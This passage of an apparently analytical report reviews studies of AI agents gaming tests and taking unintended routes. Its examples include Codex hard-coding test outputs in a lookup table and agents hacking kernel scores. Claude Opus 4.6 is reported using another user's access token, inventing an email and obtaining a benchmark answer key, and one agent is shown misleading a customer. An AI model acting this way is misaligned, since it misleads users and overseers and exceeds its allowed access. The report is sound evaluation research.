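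Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a related limit on short programming problems. Sampling until a program passes imperfect tests does not lower the probability that a passing program is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling however many samples the system draws. When wrong programs that passed were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Most of these programs are presumably honest mistakes, but a search that selects programs only by test results treats them the same as shortcuts.

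### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect in long programming tasks. Agents had to write 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a parser for a data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the *visible* tests, which check one feature at a time, but never sees the *held-out* tests, which check features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification also requires these combinations to work, so a correct program passes both sets. The *gap* is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

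An inner agent (Codex, Claude Code or OpenCode) writes the code with ordinary tool calls. An outer search treats each version of the whole program as a node and decides which version the agent works on next. The study compared three outer searches:

- *AIDE* builds on the version with the highest visible score. It can also draft a new version or debug a broken one, so its tree has several branches.
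- *Linear* improves the latest version repeatedly and returns the last one.
- *Autoresearch* also follows a single chain but keeps the version with the best visible score so far.

Visible scores were close to the maximum in most settings, while held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code had a gap between the two of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points with each of the three searches. Codex had its best held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE and better held-out scores with the other two.

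These results give the third premise little support. Linear returns its last version whatever the score, so it should have the smallest gaps if selection by score were their main cause, but with Claude Code it did not. The inner agent also works towards the visible tests, which may matter more than how the outer search picks among its results.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap over the steps of the search, plotting its average over the middle half of the runs and its 90th percentile. This average never reached zero. It started lower for Codex and Claude Code and rose in the later steps, while OpenCode had the largest average for most of the search. When they grouped the runs by strategy, the average rose with AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter with Autoresearch. The 90th percentile stayed high and often grew.

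A growing gap between the visible and held-out pass rates doesn't have to mean more gaming. A program that passes no tests has a gap of zero, so the gap can grow as the program improves. Suppose a database passes 30% of the visible tests and 25% of the held-out tests at first, and later passes 100% and 80%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 20, but the database is much better.

The gap also grows with the size of the task. Each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program adds about 27 points to the 90th-percentile gap. The figure in the abstract is 28 points, with no mention of the percentile. The R² is 0.21, so length accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

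Program length does not measure the amount of search, though. Long programs have more interactions between features, but here they had about as many visible tests as short ones (54 and 53 on average), so those tests covered a smaller share of what could go wrong.

### Gaming or incompetence

The main doubt about SpecBench is that a gap can appear either because the agent gamed the tests or because it could not write the program. Two of the benchmark's cases show the difference.

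In the first, Codex had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into a form a computer can run. Working under AIDE, it wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same search, it used an existing compiler to work out the expected output of every visible test program and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version, which looks up the input and returns the stored output, passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE chose it over the genuine compiler. All three premises hold in this case.

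In the second case, agents wrote a database with separate code for each feature and no shared record of which columns were available. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say this is not deliberate. In this report's terms, it is closer to a mistake than to an unintended solution, because the agents took an acceptable approach but built the program badly.

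The paper reports that deliberate exploits are rare and that failures like the database's are much more common. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if many gaps come from lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, without using SpecBench's tests. The compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs, and gaming the visible tests can't explain that gap.

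Adding visible tests for combinations of features had mixed effects. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the tests required it. The gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points.

SpecBench also has a possible conflict of interest, because all four of its authors work at Weco AI and three of them (Srikanth, Wu and Jiang) helped write the paper that introduced the AIDE search. That paper, *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), specifies that the search returns the candidate with the highest evaluation score, so its choice of the lookup table followed from its design. SpecBench does report results that make AIDE look bad, including the lookup table. Its conclusion that the search algorithm matters less than the model is more convenient for Weco, and other groups should check it.

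*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) separates gaming from incompetence better because its tasks contain an optional shortcut. In one task, an agent predicts a number for samples from known sources, such as users or devices. It can learn a rule from 50 measured features or look up earlier values for the same source. The lookup scores better on the public test but fails on a hidden test with new sources.

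Language-model judges classified 57.1% of the results from seven agents as reward hacking, meaning the agent raised its score without achieving the real objective. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges counted as hacking. The hacking rate was 54.0% when the prompt warned against such shortcuts and 60.2% when it did not.

The label is questionable when the prompt gives no warning, because looking up a known customer's history is sensible if all future customers are known too. The 54.0% figure is harder to dismiss. Prasad and colleagues' result supports the first premise, but they did not compare search budgets, so it does not show whether the rate grows with more search.

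### More steps, and a different kind of search

The SpecBench paper also reprints an earlier study by the same four researchers that did vary the number of steps. Agents tried to speed up 43 *kernels*, which are small programs for graphics processors. The score measured only the kernel's speed, but the real objective was faster training of a complete model that uses the kernel.

After ten steps of tree search, the share of tasks with a gain in the score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real gain. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. This is the most direct evidence for the argument, but it has two weaknesses. First, a kernel can be legitimately faster by itself and make no difference to training, for example because it accounts for little of the total time. Second, the figures cover all tasks, including those where the agent had made no progress yet, so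 the difference can grow simply because more tasks have gains. If 33% of tasks had a gain in the score after ten steps and 72% after 100, and four in five of those gains were unreal both times, the difference would grow from about 26 to 58 points.

A later Weco study suggests that the kind of search matters as well as the amount. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite the code of another, starting from a simplified AIDE. They kept a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions scored better on data the agent could not see while working. Seven of the 99 proposed rewrites passed.

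They then tested the agents on kernel tasks, which had not been used in the selection. The original agent hacked the score in 55% of 38 test cases (about 21), and the final agent did so in 32% (about 12). Weco's human-designed agent did so in 39%.

The original agent always built on the highest-scoring candidate. The final agent chose among five broad approaches, using a rule that, like UCT, gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it also took the best solution so far and continued it with a different approach. But the rewrites also added a reminder to every code-writing prompt that hidden data would decide the grade, so the study can't show which change reduced the hacking. It also has only 38 cases.

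The drop probably did not come from searching less, because the final agent's prompts were much shorter, and shorter prompts can allow more steps for the same money. The outer search over rewrites also illustrates the table's last column. It generated 100 agents and ranked them on hidden data, so the extra search mostly found better agents.

### Choosing the best of N with a faulty verifier

With coding agents, it is often unclear how wrong the score is. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding errors to the score themselves in an experiment with simulated robots. They used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The tasks include putting an apple on a plate, with constraints such as not touching a nearby hand.

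The robot's movements are chosen by *best-of-N selection*. The model proposes N short movements, a verifier simulates each one and gives it a reward that weights safety and progress equally, and the robot carries out the movement with the highest reward. This repeats up to 40 times per task. The researchers made the verifier inaccurate, either by adding errors of around 10 cm to the object positions it predicted or by making its simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They used an accurate simulator to measure the true reward of each chosen movement.

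In the apple task with position errors, the verifier's reward kept rising as N went from 5 to 50, while the true reward of the same movements fell. The outcomes of whole tasks were more mixed:

| Setting | N | Completed safely | Broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 tasks, accurate verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 tasks, faulty verifiers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
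| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Handing over a soda can, position errors | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

Khattar and colleagues chose the last three rows after seeing the results. Over all 60 tasks, more candidates slightly increased safe completions even with a faulty verifier, though the increase was about twice as large with an accurate one.

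Statistics explains part of this pattern. The highest of many inaccurate scores tends to be a large overestimate. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the largest of five averages 1.2 standard deviations, and the largest of 50 averages 2.2. The highest score therefore rises with the number of candidates, even if they are all equally good.

This alone doesn't make the true reward fall. If quality and error are normal and independent, the winner's quality still rises with N, but more slowly than its score. Quality falls only if the errors depart from this pattern, for example if they are larger for bad candidates than for good ones.

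The researchers also tested a rule that considers only movements the verifier predicts to be safe. With position errors, the number of choices that were in fact unsafe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. No filter that relies on the verifier's predictions can catch these choices. Some of the rise may be because the count for five candidates leaves out 268 decisions where the verifier rejected all five.

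Picking a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores, gave somewhat more safe completions than always picking the top-scoring one. With 75 candidates and an arm that was too responsive in the verifier's simulation, the rate rose from 47.8% to 52.2%.

As in the robot study, an agent that samples 50 candidate tool calls and runs the one its judge scores highest tends to pick calls that the judge overrates. The size of the effect is probably different, because arm movements vary continuously while sampled tool calls tend to cluster around a few options, so extra samples may give the judge few new candidates to misjudge. A judge of tool calls may also make the same mistake every time, such as ignoring who else receives an email. In that case, one bad candidate is enough, so the risk depends on whether the model ever proposes it. The robot study also used one model in simulation,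 and its violations were events such as collisions, which are closer to mistakes than to shortcuts.

### BOA: searching for unsafe runs

The second premise requires an estimate of p, but a few test runs may not include a rare event. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching for such events. Its system, BOA, explores the runs an agent could produce for a given prompt and uses a language model to judge whether each is safe.

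It first needs a rule for which runs are likely enough to matter. A fixed cutoff would not work, because every extra token lowers a run's probability, and almost any long run would fall below it. BOA therefore compares runs of the same length. A run of n tokens counts if its probability is at least

τ(n) = ε · L(n).

L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens, taken over runs of at least that length that the model would produce. The tester chooses ε, usually far below 1. When L(n) is 10⁻³⁰ and ε is 0.01, a run counts if its probability is at least 10⁻³². This probability includes only the model's own tokens, with the tools' replies treated as fixed.

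Lin and colleagues describe this as a comparison with a typical run, but a few very probable runs can raise the average far above the typical value. If the model has two options for every token, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and ε = 0.01, only about 13% of its 100-token runs would pass the threshold, so most of what the agent does would not count.

The search uses a tree with two levels. Within one turn of the model, each node is a chunk of four tokens, and the search starts broadly and then favours branches that look likely to become unsafe. Across turns, each node is a complete turn, connected to the next by the result of a tool call, and the search is breadth-first.

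The result is a *safety score*, defined as the total probability of the safe runs divided by the total probability of all runs above the threshold. In the experiments, however, Lin and colleagues report the fraction of *explored* runs that the judge called safe, which can be very different. If there is one safe run with probability 0.98 and two unsafe runs with probability 0.01 each, the defined score is 0.98, but the reported fraction is 0.33 if the search explores all three.

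The steering makes the difference larger because it directs more of the search to unsafe branches. A reported score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the agent's real runs would be unsafe. Weighting each explored run by its probability would remove part of the distortion, but the score would still include no information about the runs the search skipped.

Malformed tool calls count as safe because they never reach the environment. This is reasonable for measuring harm, but a model can score well just because it can't write a working call. In deployment, the harness would often return an error, and the agent might get the call right on its next try.

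The tests used 72 prompts from an existing safety benchmark, although the paper describes sampling six prompts from each of eight risk categories, which would give 48. They covered four open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion. The researchers chose the prompts by how the models behaved under *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token. On half of the prompts in the described sample, some models were safe and others were not, so the averages don't represent ordinary use.

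The larger Qwen model had the highest average score, 0.53, and the larger Llama had 0.52. On prompts where greedy decoding was safe for all four models, the larger Llama scored 0.88, so on average 12% of the runs explored for each prompt were unsafe. On the mixed prompts, the larger Qwen scored 0.55 and the smallest Llama scored 0.18. The smallest Llama made many invalid calls, which should have raised its score.

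These results show that an agent whose most probable run is safe can have unsafe runs nearby, so p is above zero for some prompts that look harmless in a single test, but they don't measure p. "Unsafe" also covers runs that carry out a user's harmful request, which count as intended here.

Lin and colleagues say that BOA finds unsafe runs that sampling misses, but the comparison they report is with one greedy run per prompt. For most of the models, the search used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary samples. Comparing BOA with that many samples would have been fairer, and the samples would also have given a direct estimate of how often the agent is unsafe.

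## What agents do when the intended route fails

In the calculations so far, each attempt had a fixed chance of ending in an unintended solution. But an agent has its earlier failures in its context, and these may change what it tries next. To find out whether they do, we need to know what state the intended route was in when the agent left it.

### Three conditions

- The intended route is *blocked* if no sequence of available calls passes the goal test by means the user would accept. In the Dana task, this would happen if the folder's owner had left the company and nobody answered access requests.
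- It is *open but hard* if such a sequence exists but the agent rarely finds it within its budget. The owner might grant access only after a third request on the right form.
- It is *open and easy* if the agent usually succeeds when it tries. In the original task, the owner agrees at once.

When the intended route is blocked, every run that passes the goal test is unintended. In the first-success formula, p/(p + q), the chance q of an intended success is zero, so the result is 1 for any nonzero chance p of an unintended success. The user would accept only a run in which the agent stops and explains the problem, but most goal tests count that as a failure. An unintended sequence should appear soon after the agent notices the block.

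If the intended route is hard, an unintended sequence should appear late, after many ordinary calls. Failure can't be the cause of an unintended sequence on an easy route. One that appears there should come at the start, because the policy assigns it a higher probability than the intended sequence, as it does with list_users in the Dana task.

When an unintended sequence appears late in a run, the agent's earlier failures may not have caused it. Even if every call has the same small chance of starting such a sequence, a longer run is more likely to contain one. To show that failure changes the agent's behaviour, researchers would have to find that the chance per call rises after failures.

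The agent and anyone reading the log also often have trouble telling whether a route is blocked or just hard. For example, a thousand failed searches for a page look much the same whether or not the page exists.

### Blocked routes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports how often several models hacked two kinds of coding task. The first kind is difficult problems that earlier models had often hacked, for example by hard-coding the expected results. The second kind is impossible by design, so an agent can only give up or hack.

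| Model | Difficult tasks | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, with a prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 30% | 23% |

This fits the prediction, but the two sets differ in other ways. The difficult tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so training may have removed hacking specifically on those tasks. Many of the impossible tasks are also badly underspecified. A cleaner comparison would test agents on the same task with the intended route open and with it closed. ImpossibleBench comes closer to this because its contradictory tasks are altered versions of ordinary ones.

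The prompt in the last column forbids hard-coding and also asks the agent to say if a task is unreasonable, which gives it an acceptable way to stop. The figures don't show which of the two instructions helped.

Anthropic also edited desktop environments to make the intended solution impossible. Opus 4.6 often worked around the problem without asking, even when the system prompt discouraged this. Such prompts had been enough to stop earlier models. When asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote the email from invented information and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a code repository that did not exist, it created both the repository and the issue.

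In a case from Anthropic's internal use, an employee asked Opus 4.6 to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model had no login. It found another user's access token on an internal system and used it, although it was aware whose token it was. Whether the intended route was blocked depends on whether asking the employee for help counts as a call. If the agent could have asked the employee to log in, the route was open and took one extra message.

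In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. They were among some 1,200 agents that had made contact with one another during a security evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

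### The BrowseComp runs

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on it in two ways. In one, a single agent searched until it had an answer or had used 10 million tokens. In the other, an orchestrator could only delegate to subagents, which searched the web and ran code.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes what happened on two of the questions in the second set-up. The order of attempts was roughly this:

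1. The model searched the web in the ordinary way. On one question it used about 30 million tokens, across dozens of sites and twelve languages, and hundreds of searches failed.
2. It turned to the question itself, which was so specific that the model suspected an exam or a benchmark. It also considered that the question might have no answer and test whether an AI would admit that.
3. It went through known benchmarks, ruling out one called GAIA after checking 122 of its questions.
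4. It identified BrowseComp and obtained the answer key.

On one question the model then confirmed the answer with a normal web search, and on the other it submitted the answer directly. It tried the same approach on 16 more questions but ran into technical obstacles. In four cases the model abandoned the original search to look for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer.

Anthropic's revised system card reports 11 unintended solutions with several agents (0.87% of the questions) and 3 with one agent (0.24%). Only two of the 11 came from recognising the test. The other nine presumably came from answers that had leaked onto the web, because Anthropic removed the leaks and ran all 11 questions again. The agents then got eight right, so the intended route was available for at least those eight. For the other three, the route may have been blocked, or the questions may just have been hard.

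Anthropic does not regard the behaviour as a safety failure, since it had not restricted how the model searched. The solutions were still unintended in the sense used here, because the testers wanted the agent to find the answers rather than copy them. They marked the three single-agent solutions as wrong.

The model looked for the benchmark on 18 questions, or 1.4% of the total. That probably understates the tendency, because the model has no reason to do this on a question it answers quickly. If ordinary search had failed for a long time on 200 questions, including these 18, the rate among those 200 would be 9%.

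### More agents or more tokens?

The set-up with several agents produced nearly four times as many unintended solutions as the other set-up. The two differed in both the number of agents and the tokens they could use, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

There is a fairly good case that token use matters. The single agent had to answer within 10 million tokens, a third of what the long run used before it changed its approach, so it could never have reached the same point. More searching also gives an agent more chances to find a leaked answer.

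The number of agents could also matter. Subagents start with fresh contexts, so they may try more varied searches. An orchestrator can also assign one subagent to an unusual idea while the others continue the main search. A single agent would have to interrupt its work to do this. Testing the effect of the number of agents would require running one agent with 30 million tokens, or several agents that share 10 million.

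The difference may also be smaller than it looks. If both set-ups had the same underlying rate, 14 cases would still split at least as unevenly as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time. The counts also may not be comparable, because the three single-agent cases are ones that Anthropic's original check missed, and that check may have caught others. For a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports 11 cases with several agents and 9 additional ones with a single agent. A large general effect of using several agents should have appeared there too.

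### The renamed account

In the long BrowseComp run, the agent reached an unintended solution after a very large amount of ordinary work, but in a run from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, the agent did something strange early on.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Alex. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It never copied the repository or restored the account's name.

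The run has 98 agent actions, so the renaming must have come within the first 17 or so. If Alex was in the directory, the intended route was available and probably easy, and a long series of failures can't explain why the agent abandoned it. Renaming an account also wouldn't work as a shortcut, because it doesn't make Alex answer, so the choice looks more like confusion than a deliberate trick. But the sequence still counts as unintended, even though it failed, because the agent made the change in pursuit of the goal and the user is unlikely to accept it.

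Wang and colleagues use this run as an illustration. Their main sample is 95 other failed runs in which several agents worked together on questions or programming tasks. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the agents' error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically responded with a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief that had led to the old one.

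When agents fail, they may therefore carry on with a mistake more often than they attempt a dramatic workaround. The sample can't establish this, because the agents worked in sandboxes and only three of the runs could have changed a shared or outside system. A language model also made all the annotations, and no human checked their overall reliability. In the human-labeled runs, the step the model marked as the origin of the error was within one step of the human label 59% of the time.

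### Inspecting logs in bulk

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for 21,730 runs in total. They used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks for shortcuts, violated instructions and other behaviours defined in advance, then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand.

In eight reported cases on AssistantBench, a set of web-research questions, an agent came across the benchmark's own answer online. In one published log, an agent found a benchmark file at step 3 of a possible 20, noted that it contained the question but not the answer, and returned to ordinary search. In another, an agent found a file at step 16 that did contain the answer, and then planned a search to confirm it. The second agent had fewer steps left and also had an answer, so we can't tell from these logs which difference affected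 what it did. Both agents found the files while searching for something else, unlike Opus 4.6, which deliberately looked for one.

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers by running their code. When a program it needed kept failing, one agent wrote that it would take the answers from the text of the code instead. Another guessed which of two methods would use more energy, based on how such methods typically behave.

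Agents met a crashed browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed, so many tasks that benchmark designers consider solvable may have been blocked in practice. Testing the prediction about blocked routes would also require knowing how often agents took a shortcut after meeting an obstacle and how often they took one without meeting any.

The eight cases are probably an undercount, because checking flagged logs by hand reveals false alarms but not the cases the language model missed.

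### How often agents recover

Most failures during a run are smaller than these, such as typing into the wrong field or opening the wrong file. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents corrected such errors without help. They collected 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks. Two language models marked the errors separately, and three researchers checked every annotation, which left 1,403 errors. They counted an error as recovered once the agent had removed the obstacle, even if it never finished the task.

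| Model | Tasks | Errors per run | Errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 1.9 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 1.0 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 0.8 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 0.7 | 32.8% |

The agent in the web tasks used a different model and harness, and its logs had no screenshots that could have shown a recovery. Its low figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that recovery is harder on the web.

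Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though a few recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. They may have learned from the earlier error, but some types are also easier to fix, so an agent that fixed one such error would probably fix the next even without learning.

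Recovering from only some errors was no better than recovering from none. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Easy tasks may make both full recovery and success more likely.

These rates don't show whether the user would accept how the agent recovered. Duan and colleagues count a "valid alternative path" as recovery. If request_access failed and the agent took over the folder instead, the annotators would have to decide whether that was valid. This kind of recovery could turn a simple failure into an unintended success.

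### What counts as success

How a tester treats unintended solutions can also change how capable a model appears. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

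| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It warns that the prompt and the wording of the tasks can affect the rate.

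The estimates can differ so much because the time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, and that rate depends on how the tester scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

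When METR excluded the cheating attempts, several of the long tasks had no data left, so every attempt at them must have involved cheating. This is consistent with unintended solutions appearing on hard tasks, but long tasks also contain more calls at which cheating can start.

Counting a cheat as a failure reflects what the user would accept, but it can underestimate the model's ability, because an agent that cheated might also have been able to finish honestly. When Anthropic removed the leaked answers from BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 still solved eight of its 11 questions, and Sonnet 4.6 solved five of its 11.

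A goal test can also miss a problem when nothing blocked the agent. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a run on a customer-service benchmark in which an agent moved a traveller to the right flight and received a full score. The agent had told the traveller that the flight left at 5 p.m., when it actually left at 11 p.m. The test checked the booking but not what the agent had said to get the traveller's consent.

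### The limits of recorded runs

The best-documented cases are the ones someone found surprising enough to write up, so they show that a behaviour occurs but not how often. Even a full count of cases needs to be divided by the number of tasks where the intended route was blocked, not by the number of all tasks. If only one task in 1,000 is blocked, an agent that takes an unintended route on one task in 1,000 could be doing so on every blocked task.

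An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of what caused its choices. After hundreds of failed searches, Opus 4.6 wrote that it would try "a completely new approach", which suggests that the failures prompted the change. They may have, but a model's written reasoning may not match what determines its choice. In the four-in-a-row study, models wrote out future moves and then mostly chose as if they had looked only one move ahead.

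Few studies record the alternatives an agent considered, and an ordinary log contains only the call it made. If the first call in a Dana run is list_users, the log doesn't show whether request_access had a probability of 0.4 or 0.001. The agent would often have taken the intended route at 0.4, but almost never at 0.001.

If a harness can restore saved states, a researcher can test whether failed attempts lead an agent to take an unintended route. The researcher would return to the moment before the agent changed course and run 100 continuations with the full context, then another 100 with only the failed attempts removed. If the unintended route became much rarer in the second set, the failures were probably part of the cause. However, 100 continuations could easily miss very rare choices.

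The software that grades and stores the runs can also be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues found by inspecting logs that one customer-service agent had real test examples in its prompt, and they dropped its results. Later, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reported three errors in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Its maintainers reproduced all three in their own archive and added disclosures within five weeks.
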